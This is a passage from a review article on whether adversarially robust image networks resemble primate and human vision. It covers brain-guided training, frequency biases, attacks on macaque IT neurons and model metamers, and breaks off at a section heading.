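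The relation was reversed among adversarially trained networks. These were copies of ResNet-50 that differed in little except the amount of adversarial training they had received. More training made them more robust but also widened their channels, moving them further from the human width. The channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 66% of the variation in the networks' robustness.

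That relation depends on the attack. With a more common limit of 4 levels and 20 steps, channel width was not linked to robustness among the adversarially trained networks. The researchers think this weaker attack could not separate those networks because even a little adversarial training was enough to resist it. Among the other networks, narrower channels went with higher accuracy under this attack, as expected.

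Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. Their comparison cannot show this, because the networks with narrow channels also differ from the others in design and training data. A direct test would compare networks that differ only in the frequencies they have learned to use. When Shao and colleagues trained networks to favour the 28–56 band, the networks became easier to fool.

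## Networks trained to match successive areas of the human visual cortex

Shao and colleagues trained networks on the 28–56 band to explain their own earlier result. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024), Shao, Ma and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs and simultaneously imitate the brain's responses to them, a method they call neural guidance. The networks became harder to fool, and those that imitated later areas of the visual cortex gained more than those that imitated V1.

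Every area of the visual cortex receives a signal that the eye has already filtered, so a network trained to match any of them might learn to ignore detail that the eye removes. If only the eye's filtering mattered, matching V1 should help as much as matching a later area. A larger gain from matching a later area would suggest that processing beyond V1 matters, provided that the comparison between areas is fair.

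### How neural guidance works

The brain responses come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The main experiments use scans of one person, who looked at nearly 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes, most of them three times. An area's response to a photograph is a list of activity levels, one for each small block of tissue the scanner can distinguish.

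The classifier had to learn from ImageNet photographs, which nobody had viewed in the scanner. So Shao and colleagues first trained a separate network, or "neural predictor", for each area to estimate how that area would respond to any photograph. They trained the predictors on 8,859 of the scanned photographs and checked them on the other 982. They then fixed the predictors' weights and used the estimated responses as targets for the classifier.

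The classifier itself was a ResNet-18, which sorted photographs into 50 ImageNet categories similar to the scenes from the scanner. Its second-to-last layer fed two outputs, one for the label and one for the brain response. Training minimized

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,\ell\big(f^{t}(z_i),\,y_i\big)+\alpha\,\big\|f^{n}(z_i)-g(x_i)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here z_i is the second-to-last layer's response to photograph x_i. The first term is the ordinary classification loss for the label output f^t and the correct label y_i. The second is the squared distance between the brain output f^n and the target g(x_i), weighted by α. Both terms adjust the layers below, so the network has to learn features that serve both outputs.

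Four comparison networks tested simpler explanations for any gain. One was trained without guidance. Another imitated an untrained predictor with random weights, to test whether any second target would help. The other two imitated either the V1 predictor or the temporal–occipital predictor, but with its responses paired with the wrong photographs. If these two had improved, it would have meant that noise with the general character of brain activity was enough to produce the gain.

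For the attacks, the researchers removed the brain output and computed white-box PGD perturbations on the rest of the network. They divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean pictures.

### The order of the areas

All seven guided networks resisted the attacks better than the four comparison networks, which were about equally easy to fool. The table's last column gives, for each area, the average share of the variation in the scans that comes from the picture rather than from noise.

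| Area | Known role | Robustness of the guided network | Signal in the scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Edges and other simple features | Lowest of the seven, level with V2 | 31% |
| V2 | Low-level detail, texture boundaries | Level with V1 | 30% |
| V4 | First signs of tolerance to changes in an object | Above V1 and V2 | 32% |
| Lateral occipital (LO) | Overall shape | Above V4 | 29% |
| Ventral occipital (VO) | Objects | Above LO | 32% |
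| Posterior parahippocampal (PHC) | Scenes | Above LO | 30% |
| Temporal–occipital (TO) | Motion, three-dimensional shape | Highest | 43% |

The largest gain in accuracy was 22%, according to slides for a talk by Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness*. The 22% is probably a difference in the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, the measure most of their graphs show.

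The order of the areas was the same under four other attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, one of which needs no gradients. That makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation. The order also held when the researchers reused the networks' features to write captions, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, though the gains there were smaller.

Shao and colleagues also tried perturbations computed on the unguided network, a transfer attack that is closer to what people face. Networks guided by later areas resisted these perturbations better. For comparison, the researchers trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes a network's output change more gradually as the picture changes. At similar levels of smoothness, the guided networks were harder to fool with the transferred perturbations. Guidance had therefore made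 the networks smoother and also moved their weak points away from those of an ordinary network.

*Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the study, offers an explanation for the gains in robustness based on how the brain groups pictures. If the response to each picture is treated as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, the points for all pictures of dogs form a cloud, which the paper calls a category manifold. In later visual areas, these clouds are more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary. Guided networks acquired the same properties, and how far they did so predicted how much their robustness improved.

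The researchers then guided networks with the category manifolds alone, without training them to match the response to each picture. This was enough to reproduce the general rise from early areas to late ones. On this account the protection is central, because the eye does not sort pictures into categories such as dogs and llamas.

### Whether V1 had a fair test

Guidance from V1 may have worked poorly partly because it was applied to the wrong layer. Shao and colleagues applied all the guidance to the second-to-last layer, which averages each of its 512 features over the whole picture and so keeps little information about where anything is. V1 is laid out as a map of the visual field, and its response depends on where each edge falls, so a layer of averages is badly suited to reproducing that map. Kong and colleagues compared networks with macaque V1 and found the best match in layers between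 the shallow and middle parts of a network.

Other researchers have paired V1 with early layers. These studies mostly found better robustness, according to *Monkey upload*, which aligns networks with the macaque visual system at several stages. The VOneBlock in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* puts a simulated V1 at the front of the network and also improves robustness. Results from guiding a late layer with V1 therefore probably understate what V1 can contribute.

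V1 may also be a weak guide wherever it is applied. *Monkey upload* points out that V1 responds to simple features such as edges and bars, so slight changes in a picture can alter its response. A network that copied V1 perfectly would copy that sensitivity too.

The mismatch between V1 and the late layer affects comparisons among the later areas less, because their responses depend less on exact position. The networks guided by VO, PHC and TO did better than the one guided by LO, and all four did better than the one guided by V4. To settle the question for V1, researchers would have to pair each area with the layer that suits it best and compare the gains in otherwise identical networks.

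Even the gain from matching V1 may be partly central in origin. An fMRI signal builds up over seconds, so it mixes V1's first response with the feedback that arrives from later areas a fraction of a second afterwards. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the two helped.

### Signal quality and the choice of targets

TO may have ranked first for robustness because its scans were clearer. About 43% of the variation in its responses came from the picture, against 29–32% in the other six areas, and its predictor was also the most accurate. Its rank is also surprising because TO is best known for its sensitivity to motion, and researchers less often study its role in recognizing objects. The jump from the other late areas to TO is therefore weak evidence that robustness keeps increasing towards the end of the ventral stream.

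Signal quality does not explain the rest of the order. V1's scans were slightly clearer than those of LO and PHC, but the networks trained to match LO and PHC were more robust. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with scans of three more people. The exact order varied, but later areas consistently gave larger gains than V1 and V2, even where the early areas had the clearer signal. Among the later areas, clearer scans tended to go with larger gains.

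A harder problem is that the training targets are a network's estimates of brain responses rather than measured responses. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that networks built to predict human fMRI responses are very easy to fool. The predictors used for neural guidance were ResNet-18s with no special protection, so they probably share this weakness. If so, the guided networks cannot simply have copied robustness from the predictors, which makes their gain more interesting. But the targets contain only what an ordinary network could learn about the brain from some 9,000 photographs.

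The controls don't show whether the targets had to come from a brain, because neither the random nor the shuffled targets carry useful information about the picture. A better control would use meaningful targets from another source, such as people's ratings of how similar the pictures are, or written descriptions of them. Later areas separate categories better than V1 does, so their responses may work as richer labels. If descriptions worked as well as responses from TO, the benefit would still come from something more abstract than early vision, but we would learn less about how the brain achieves its robustness.

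### Low frequencies and the human channel

The eye could still be involved indirectly, because it weakens fine detail and cortical areas further along the ventral stream are tuned to coarser patterns. The guided networks may have been robust only because they had learned to rely on coarser patterns, or on the human channel that Subramanian and colleagues had identified. In 2026, Shao and colleagues tested both possibilities.

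They first measured which spatial frequencies each network relied on. An attack limited to small perturbations should concentrate them at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive, so they computed PGD perturbations of up to 4 levels out of 255 and measured how each perturbation's power was spread across six frequency bands. They then compared the change in each band's share of the power, relative to the unguided network, with the gain in robustness. The comparison covered the seven guided networks and three of the controls.

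| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation between share of power and gain in robustness (Spearman's ρ) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 | 0.033 |
| 28–56 (the human channel) | 0.98 | < 0.001 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 | 0.004 |

Spearman's ρ compares rankings, and with ten networks a value of 0.98 means that the two rankings are identical except for two swaps between neighbours. The result for 7–14 cycles is much weaker and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the testing of six bands.

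Even the correlation of 0.98 is weak evidence of a cause, because many properties change together from V1 to TO, and any of them would correlate with robustness in these networks. The shares of power must also add up to 100%, so a smaller share in one band means a larger share in the others. If guidance makes a network less vulnerable to fine patterns for some other reason, more of the attack's power will fall in the remaining bands, and the network will appear to rely more on them.

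So the researchers changed the networks' frequency preferences directly. Any picture is a sum of gratings, each with an amplitude (how strong its stripes are) and a phase (where the stripes fall). If the phases in one band are random, that band keeps its power but no longer shows the object. Shao and colleagues kept the original phases inside a chosen band and scrambled them elsewhere, with a mask M that runs from 1 inside the band to 0 far outside it:

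$$\varphi' = \angle\big(M e^{i\varphi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\varphi_r}\big)$$

Here φ is the original phase, φ_r is a random phase, φ′ is the phase in the altered picture, and ∠ is the angle of the combined value. A network trained on such pictures must use the intact band to find the object. The researchers altered 30% of the training pictures for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one. They trained five ResNet-18s from scratch in each condition, then attacked them with pixel changes of 1 to 7 levels on 2,500 otherwise unaltered photographs.

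Training networks towards the human channel made them rely more on the intended band, as planned, but also made them easier to fool, and the strong bias did more harm than the weak one. Training towards both the human channel and frequencies below 3.5 cycles came closest to reproducing the frequency profile of the guided networks, but it also left networks less robust than ordinary training did.

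Training towards low frequencies alone produced anywhere from no change to a modest gain. One version kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles, another was based on a fixed amount of blur, and a third was based on a mixture of blurs that imitates human visual experience. The two blur-based versions also preserved part of the human channel.

The reverse experiment scrambled one band and left the rest of the picture intact. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. The human channel is therefore neither sufficient for robustness in these networks nor especially necessary.

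The guided networks had started from pretrained weights, so Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks in the same way for a direct comparison. The version restricted to the lowest frequencies shifted its reliance about twice as far as the guided networks had, but was no more robust than any of them. The mixed-blur version shifted up to four times as far and was as robust as the LO-guided network.

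Shao and colleagues conclude that a preference for low frequencies contributes at most a little to the effect of guidance. This is reasonable, since the LO-guided network gained as much robustness with hardly any shift towards low frequencies. Still, matching the robustness of the LO-guided network is notable for a network never trained on brain data. A preference for low frequencies may be a separate route to robustness, and blur in the eye could encourage it.

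The low-frequency gain depends on the method, however. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same project, describes experiments with filtered pictures and added noise in which no frequency bias improved robustness. The full study also found no gain from filtering. Its explanation is that filtering only makes the unwanted bands less available, so a network can still use what remains of them, whereas scrambled bands mislead it.

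The networks' internal responses fit the same account. For 1,000 photographs, the researchers measured the distance between the responses to every pair of pictures, in each network and in V1, V4 and TO. Most of the frequency-trained networks resembled the brain no more than ordinary ones did. The strong mixed-blur networks resembled V1 and V4 slightly more, but still much less than the networks guided by those areas did. Frequency training seems to teach a network which frequencies to use, but not what information to extract from them.

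These experiments changed the networks' training images but not their structure. In the brain, however, each neuron's wiring may fix the frequencies it prefers. Shao and colleagues mention work by Li and colleagues, who made a network more robust by placing a fixed blurring layer in front of it. But such a layer also changes the gradients that an attack uses, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

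### Recordings from monkey IT cortex

Electrodes avoid some of the problems with scans because they record from neurons directly. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques and adjusted networks so that their late layers responded more like IT cortex, while the networks stayed accurate at recognizing objects. They measured the resemblance on animals whose recordings they had not used in training.

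Networks that resembled IT more closely were harder to fool, and their errors on individual pictures were more like people's. This agrees with the main finding from neural guidance, that imitating a late area can protect a network, and it comes from a different species and a different way of measuring the brain. It doesn't test the order of the areas, because the researchers aligned the networks only with IT.

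The gains carried over to pictures with different statistics but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training set. People's resistance does not seem limited in this way. The networks may have learned how IT responds to particular objects but not the general principle behind its responses. Dapello and colleagues call for larger sets of recordings. Neural guidance could have the same limitation, since Shao and colleagues chose their 50 categories to resemble the pictures shown in the scanner.

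Aligning networks with cruder measurements of brain activity improves their robustness less. In *Limited but Consistent Gains in Adversarial Robustness by Co-Training Object Recognition Models*, Guo et al. (2024) co-trained models with human EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and found limited but consistent gains.

### The size of the gains

Neural guidance protects a network much less than adversarial training does. Most of the neural guidance results are given as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean pictures. On this measure, adversarial training gained 71 to 77 percentage points in the tests by Shah and Raj, while guidance gained at most 22. The comparison is rough, because the pictures and attacks differed and the guided networks had not trained on attacks. But people have not practised on such attacks either, and they withstand changes far larger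 than the 7 levels used to compare the guided networks.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT, using a measure based on the decisions that each system's activity supports. The robust networks matched the recordings no better than ordinary networks did, though adversarial training had made them less like ordinary networks. If robustness depended on having late stages like the brain's, the robust networks should have resembled V4 and IT more closely.

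Kong and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training improves the match to macaque V1. So a network can become very hard to fool while becoming more like V1 but no more like V4 or IT. Imitating a late area is one way for a network to gain some robustness. Human robustness may also come partly from the late areas, but the network results do not establish that it does.

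## Attacks aimed at neurons in monkey visual cortex

Networks trained to imitate IT cortex become somewhat harder to fool, but this does not show how IT cortex itself responds to small perturbations. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, measured that response by attacking individual recording sites in a macaque's IT cortex. The neurons responded strongly to the small changes, which the team and others in the field had thought unlikely.

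### Measuring a site's sensitivity

A recording site is the spot around one electrode, which usually picks up several neurons at once. Let r_i(x) be the firing of site i when the monkey sees picture x. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that changes this firing the most, in either direction, within a limit ε:

$$s_i(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|\,r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\,\big|$$

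Here ε limits the total change across all pixels (the L2 norm), with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73. If a change of ε = 1 is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture, each value changes by about two-thirds of a level on a 0-to-255 scale.

A site's firing comes in spikes per second and a network unit's output in arbitrary numbers, so the raw changes cannot be compared. Guo and colleagues therefore averaged the change over many pictures and divided it by σ_i, the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered pictures:

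$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,[\,s_i(x,\varepsilon)\,]}{\sigma_i}$$

A value of 1 means the perturbation changes the site's response about as much as the response normally varies between pictures.

### Six days of refitting

Nobody can compute a gradient through a monkey's brain, so the researchers attacked a model of 21 sites instead. They started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had matched other IT recordings best in their preliminary tests, and connected one of its late layers to 21 outputs, one for each site. They then repeated three steps over six days:

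1. They took a new set of pictures and used PGD to compute perturbations that should raise or lower each site's firing in the model. They kept whichever had the larger predicted effect.
2. They showed the monkey the clean and altered pictures in random order, for 100 milliseconds each, and counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.
3. They retrained the whole model on the day's recordings, including the responses to the perturbations, and used the new model the next day.

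The attacks became more effective as the model improved. At ε = 1, the perturbations changed the sites' firing 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second. Random noise and blending a picture with one from another category both had much less effect. Guo and colleagues think this is why the field had underestimated the neurons' sensitivity. A clean picture and its altered version appeared about 25 minutes apart on average, so adaptation to a repeated picture is unlikely to explain the difference in the neurons' responses.

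### How sensitive the sites were

For comparison, the researchers attacked units in the second-to-last layer of several networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the perturbations changed a unit's response by an average of more than ten times its normal variation. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as these units, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it.

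All the sites responded more strongly as ε rose from 1 to 10. For 17 of them, the researchers also tried to reverse the site's preference among ImageNet's categories by altering pictures from the category that produced the weakest response. On average, an ε of about 4 was enough to raise the response to the level produced by the site's preferred category. At ε = 10, the altered pictures produced about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category, although they usually did not look like members of that category.

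People could hardly detect the smallest perturbations. Fifty people saw two pictures in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. When the pictures differed by a perturbation of ε = 1, people were right 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They scored 97.4% on pairs of obviously different pictures, so they were paying attention.

The sensitivity measured in the monkey is a lower bound. Sensitivity is defined by the worst perturbation within the limit, but the researchers could find only the worst one for an imperfect model of the site, and a better model might yield a more effective one. Neurons also vary randomly in their responses to the same image, and this variation would look like sensitivity if every change counted as positive. The researchers therefore counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction that the previous day's model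 had predicted, and as negative otherwise. This scoring can only make the average too low.

The measured sensitivity of the sites is a lower bound, so they may be more sensitive than the measurements show. That would strengthen the finding that adversarially trained units are at least as robust as the sites, but it might shrink the sites' tenfold advantage over the ordinary network. The comparison between sites and network units also depends on treating the network's second-to-last layer as the equivalent of IT, although an earlier layer gave the best model of the sites.

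### What gets past the eye and V1

IT lies about six anatomical stages into the visual system, so a perturbation that changes firing there must have passed through the eye, the thalamus and V1. A perturbation can therefore be too small for people to notice and still get through early vision.

This is strong evidence against a purely peripheral account of why people resist small perturbations, but only for the kind that Guo and colleagues used. They selected perturbations for their effect on IT, so anything the eye would have removed was useless to them. Perturbations made to fool an ordinary network are not selected this way, and the eye may remove much more of them.

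*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, a conference abstract, summarizes experiments by Prince, Wang and colleagues, who used many networks to design pictures that should control neurons' firing. The networks that failed to control the neurons tended to change the pictures at high spatial frequencies, which affected the neurons less. Blur in the eye could be part of the reason, though neurons in the cortex may also respond weakly to fine patterns that reach them. Recording from V1 and IT during the same attack would help separate these possibilities. Guo and colleagues recorded only from IT, so the tenfold difference from an ordinary network could arise at any stage up to that point.

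### From single sites to a decision

Guo and colleagues call their result an apparent paradox, because people's vision seems robust yet the neurons underlying it are easy to disturb. They suggest that human vision may be less robust than it seems, or that an unknown mechanism corrects the errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in a later brain area.

A third possibility needs no special mechanism. If a decision depends on a weighted sum of many neurons' responses, as DiCarlo and colleagues propose, and site i has weight w_i, a perturbation changes the sum by

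$$\Delta d=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta r_i$$

An attack on one site makes a single Δr_i large without controlling the sum. Suppose the decision depends on the average of 300 equally weighted sites, and a perturbation moves one of them by three standard deviations while the rest stay the same. The average moves by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. Changes at different sites can also cancel, so a decision can stay steady even if every contributing site is fragile.

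Later experiments confirmed that the responses of different sites can be changed fairly independently. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from three monkeys, usually from about ten IT sites at a time. They designed perturbations to shift the sites' joint response in a chosen direction while changing it as little as possible in others. The response shifted by an average of 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, about 2.6 times as much as in other directions. One site, which fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for unaltered photographs, averaged 514 for the altered ones.

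The perturbations looked nearly invisible, although the researchers did not test this formally. The researchers suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept, in which case a perturbation could greatly change IT activity without changing what the animal sees. Recordings from ten sites cannot establish this, because IT contains roughly ten million neurons and most of them were not recorded.

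*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing a decision. The researchers recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys and trained a classifier to tell human faces from monkey faces using the neurons' combined activity. The classifier was about 98% accurate on unaltered faces. The researchers then altered human faces in several ways to make them resemble monkey faces, and showed people the same pictures for at least a second each.

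Perturbations computed on 14 ordinary networks hardly affected the neurons' classification or people's choices, even at the largest size, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 28 levels. Perturbations designed with a model fitted to monkey neurons worked better. The best version of the model made the neurons' activity look like a response to a monkey face for 19% of the pictures, and people called 64% of them monkeys. That version had been fitted to only 22 neurons in one monkey.

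The ordinary networks' perturbations left the category signal in IT unchanged, so people's resistance to these pictures does not depend on a correction made after IT. If feedback had to correct an initial mistake, the perturbations should have worked better in the first part of the neurons' response, but Yuan and colleagues found no consistent signs of this. The changes were easy to see, so the eye had transmitted at least part of them, but it could still have removed the particular details that fooled the networks.

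Yuan and colleagues estimate that it takes over 100 times as much change to fool people as to fool the networks. They measure change as the average squared difference between pixel values, which makes the gap look larger than it does in terms of ε. For human faces altered towards monkeys, an attack needed a change of 750 to succeed half the time on people and 2.1 on the networks. Taking square roots gives a ratio of about 19, and the same calculation for monkey faces altered towards humans gives about 11. Even these ratios are probably too high, because the researchers could optimize attacks on the networks much more easily than attacks on people.

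### Perturbations that change what people report

If human vision is less robust than it seems, a well-aimed perturbation should change what people say they see. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues made such perturbations with adversarially trained networks. At ε = 30, the perturbations changed about 90% of answers, or steered 60% to a chosen animal when designed to do that.

The study involved 119 people and compared four versions of ResNet50, one trained normally and three trained against attacks of size 1, 3 or 10. Images altered using the normally trained version did not steer people's answers towards a chosen animal. The version trained at size 3 had the most effect. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on total change, also failed to steer answers, so simple blending does not explain the attack's effect. A limit of 30 is less than a quarter of the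 typical distance between two ImageNet photographs (about 130), and random changes of size 30 do not stop people from recognizing the object.

The method also worked on unfamiliar starting pictures. People chose the intended animal 55% of the time when the starting picture was an arbitrary photograph from the internet or social media, and 70% of the time when it was random noise.

The table compares these perturbations with those aimed at neurons. The last column shows how much each pixel value would change if the total were spread evenly.

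| Source of the perturbation | Effect | ε | Levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to IT sites (Guo and colleagues) | Changes the sites' firing, though people can hardly detect it | 1 | 0.7 |
| Model fitted to IT sites (Guo and colleagues) | Makes a site respond to its least preferred category as strongly as to its favourite | about 4 | 2.6 |
| Adversarially trained network (Gaziv and colleagues) | Changes about 90% of people's answers | 30 | 20 |
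| Ordinary network (Gaziv and colleagues) | Changes few of people's answers | 30 | 20 |
| 14 ordinary networks (Yuan and colleagues) | Hardly affects the category signal in IT or people's choices | 43 | 28 |

Single sites thus change their preferences at a much smaller ε than is needed to reliably change people's answers. Averaging over many neurons would produce this gap, but so would less precise targeting of the attacks on people. Guo and colleagues refitted their model to the same sites for six days, while Gaziv and colleagues used a network that had never been fitted to human responses. Their attack also needed about twice as large a change to mislead people as often as it misled a separately trained robust network, which suggests that it was less well matched to people.

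Guo and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would compute perturbations, record people's answers, refit the network to those answers and repeat. If people could then be misled at an ε of 4 or 5, poorly aimed earlier attacks would partly explain why human vision had seemed robust. If misleading people still required an ε near 30, the way the brain combines signals from its neurons would be the better explanation.

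Answers at ε = 30 also may not be mistakes. Guo and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that a limit above 20 is large enough to paste a different object into a picture, in which case the new answer is correct. The experiments still show that limited changes computed from adversarially trained networks can produce an animal that people recognize, unlike changes computed from ordinary networks. They are weaker evidence that human vision has the kind of flaw that makes a network call a panda a gibbon.

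### Brain scans of altered photographs

Brain scans can show how the human visual cortex responds to perturbations, though far less precisely than electrodes. In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) scanned three people, one of them an author of the study, while they viewed 40 photographs and altered versions of them. The researchers had altered each photograph by repeatedly adding random noise, keeping only the noise that made AlexNet more confident in a chosen wrong label, until AlexNet classified the image under that label. The participants also saw 40 patterns that look meaningless to people but that AlexNet confidently assigns to the photographs' categories.

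For each visual area, the researchers measured how much the responses to every pair of photographs differed. They did the same for the altered versions and correlated the two sets of differences. In V1 to V4 and in LO, an area that responds to objects, the differences for the altered photographs were similar to those for the originals. The differences for the meaningless patterns were much less similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that activity throughout these areas follows what people perceive.

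This result seems to fit the peripheral prediction that V1 should respond in nearly the same way to clean and altered pictures, but it does not show that the perturbation failed to reach V1. The researchers applied the same analysis to AlexNet, which misnamed every altered photograph. In its first seven layers, the altered photographs were still represented at least as similarly to the originals as the meaningless patterns were. The order reversed only in the output layer. This measure can therefore show a strong similarity even when a perturbation is present and effective.

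McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, applied a measure like that of Guo and colleagues to networks fitted to human brain scans to predict activity in areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Models based on different networks were about equally accurate. However, perturbations of ε = 5, which pilot tests suggested people could not detect, drastically changed the predictions of models based on ordinary networks. The predictions of models based on adversarially trained networks changed much less. The researchers attacked only the models, so whether the brain areas are also stable remains to be tested.

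### Whether robust networks see as primates do

Guo and colleagues showed that adversarially trained networks are about as sensitive to small changes as IT sites are. Other recordings suggest that the networks and the neurons are also sensitive to some of the same changes. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Both predicted IT responses to natural photographs almost equally well, but pictures designed with the adversarially trained network controlled the neurons' firing far more precisely. In a similar experiment in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), the correlation between intended and actual firing exceeded 0.8 for some recording channels.

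Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, found a related advantage in recordings from area V4 of three macaques. Most adversarially trained networks predicted the neurons' responses to both natural-looking scenes and abstract synthetic patterns better than an ordinary ResNet50 did. Networks trained against attacks of intermediate size predicted the responses best, so more robustness did not always mean a closer match.

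These studies test whether a network contains features that can predict or control neurons, but not whether the network and the brain use their features in the same way to tell objects apart. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* tests for this similarity with 3,200 pictures of objects from eight classes. For each pair of classes, such as cars and planes, the researchers found the weighted sum of responses that best separated the two. This sum, called the decision variable, shows how strongly the responses to a picture favour one class over the other. If the same cars produce planelike responses in two systems, the systems' decision variables will be correlated, even if both classify every picture correctly.

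Noise in the recordings lowers such a correlation, so the researchers split each system's neurons or units into two halves and corrected for the disagreement between them. With A₁ and A₂ for the halves of one system, B₁ and B₂ for the halves of the other, and r for the correlation between two decision variables, the corrected value is

$$\rho=\frac{\big(r_{A_1B_1}\,r_{A_1B_2}\,r_{A_2B_1}\,r_{A_2B_2}\big)^{1/4}}{\big(r_{A_1A_2}\,r_{B_1B_2}\big)^{1/2}}$$

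The correlation between two monkeys was 0.57, based on neurons in V4 and IT together. The correlation between a monkey and a network averaged 0.29 for 43 ordinary networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones. Robust networks trained by similar procedures had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another. Adversarial training had made the networks agree about which pictures were ambiguous without bringing them closer to the monkeys.

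The comparison is limited to two monkeys, with 100 neurons from each, and the agreement between the monkeys fell to 0.41 when the researchers used IT alone. The monkeys only looked at the pictures, so a classifier applied to their neurons made the decisions, not the monkeys themselves. The result also doesn't show where the difference begins, and the researchers list the eye's optics and uneven sampling among the features that future training might need to imitate.

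The result is compatible with Ren and Bashivan's. To predict a neuron's responses, they could choose whichever layer worked best and weight its units to fit the recordings. A network might therefore contain features that V4 neurons share but combine them differently when it separates cars from planes.

People's choices also differ from those of robust networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained networks, drawn from a set of four, disagreed. For example, one network might confidently call a picture a lion while another called it a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the pictures made to elicit different labels from it and another network. The majority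 choice of other people predicted an individual's answer about 85% of the time.

The figure near 50% is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other, and the average had to be 50%. One network could still have matched people much better than its rivals, but none did.

A fairer test compared people with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks that best resisted attacks agreed with people no more often than the rest.

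Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only for pictures very close to its training photographs, and many of these generated pictures are much further away. A network can therefore be about as sensitive as an IT site to small changes in a photograph, yet still differ from people in which pictures it labels as a lion and which as a retriever.

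## Images that match for a network but not for people

Researchers can also look for the reverse of adversarial images, which would be pairs of pictures that a network treats as the same but people see as quite different. Such pairs can show at which stage of the network a mismatch with people arises, which a wrong label at the output cannot.

The idea comes from research on colour. A yellow light of a single wavelength can look identical to a mixture of red and green light. *MAME* (2025), a paper on finding such matches with people's help, recounts that they led to the discovery that people do not sense wavelength directly. The eye has three kinds of cone, and each kind reduces all the light it absorbs to a single number. If x lists a light's intensity at many wavelengths, and B holds the sensitivity of each kind of cone at each wavelength, the eye's response is

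$$r = Bx$$

The list x may be very long, but r always has three numbers. Two lights with the same r look the same, because no later stage can recover the information lost at the cones. Vision scientists call physically different stimuli that look identical "metamers". For colour, the match is plainly peripheral in origin.

### Making a metamer for a network

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to artificial networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. A model metamer is an image synthesised to produce the same activity at a chosen network stage as a given natural image. A larger study, by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), is *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. It made each metamer as follows:

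1. Show the network a photograph and record the activity A of all the units at one stage.
2. Show it an image of random noise, with pixel values close to mid-grey, and record the activity A′ at the same stage.
3. Calculate the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Follow the gradient back to the pixels and change them slightly to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights alone.
5. Repeat for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size every 3,000.

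The match is never perfect, so the researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the network's activity for the two images matched far more closely than for random pairs of training pictures.

The procedure does not select for or against images that look like the photograph. If the resulting image looks nothing like the photograph, the network has discarded whatever made the photograph recognizable to people. Harrington and Deza made images in a similar way for their tests of the outer visual field, but only at one late layer.

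### Recognition at successive stages

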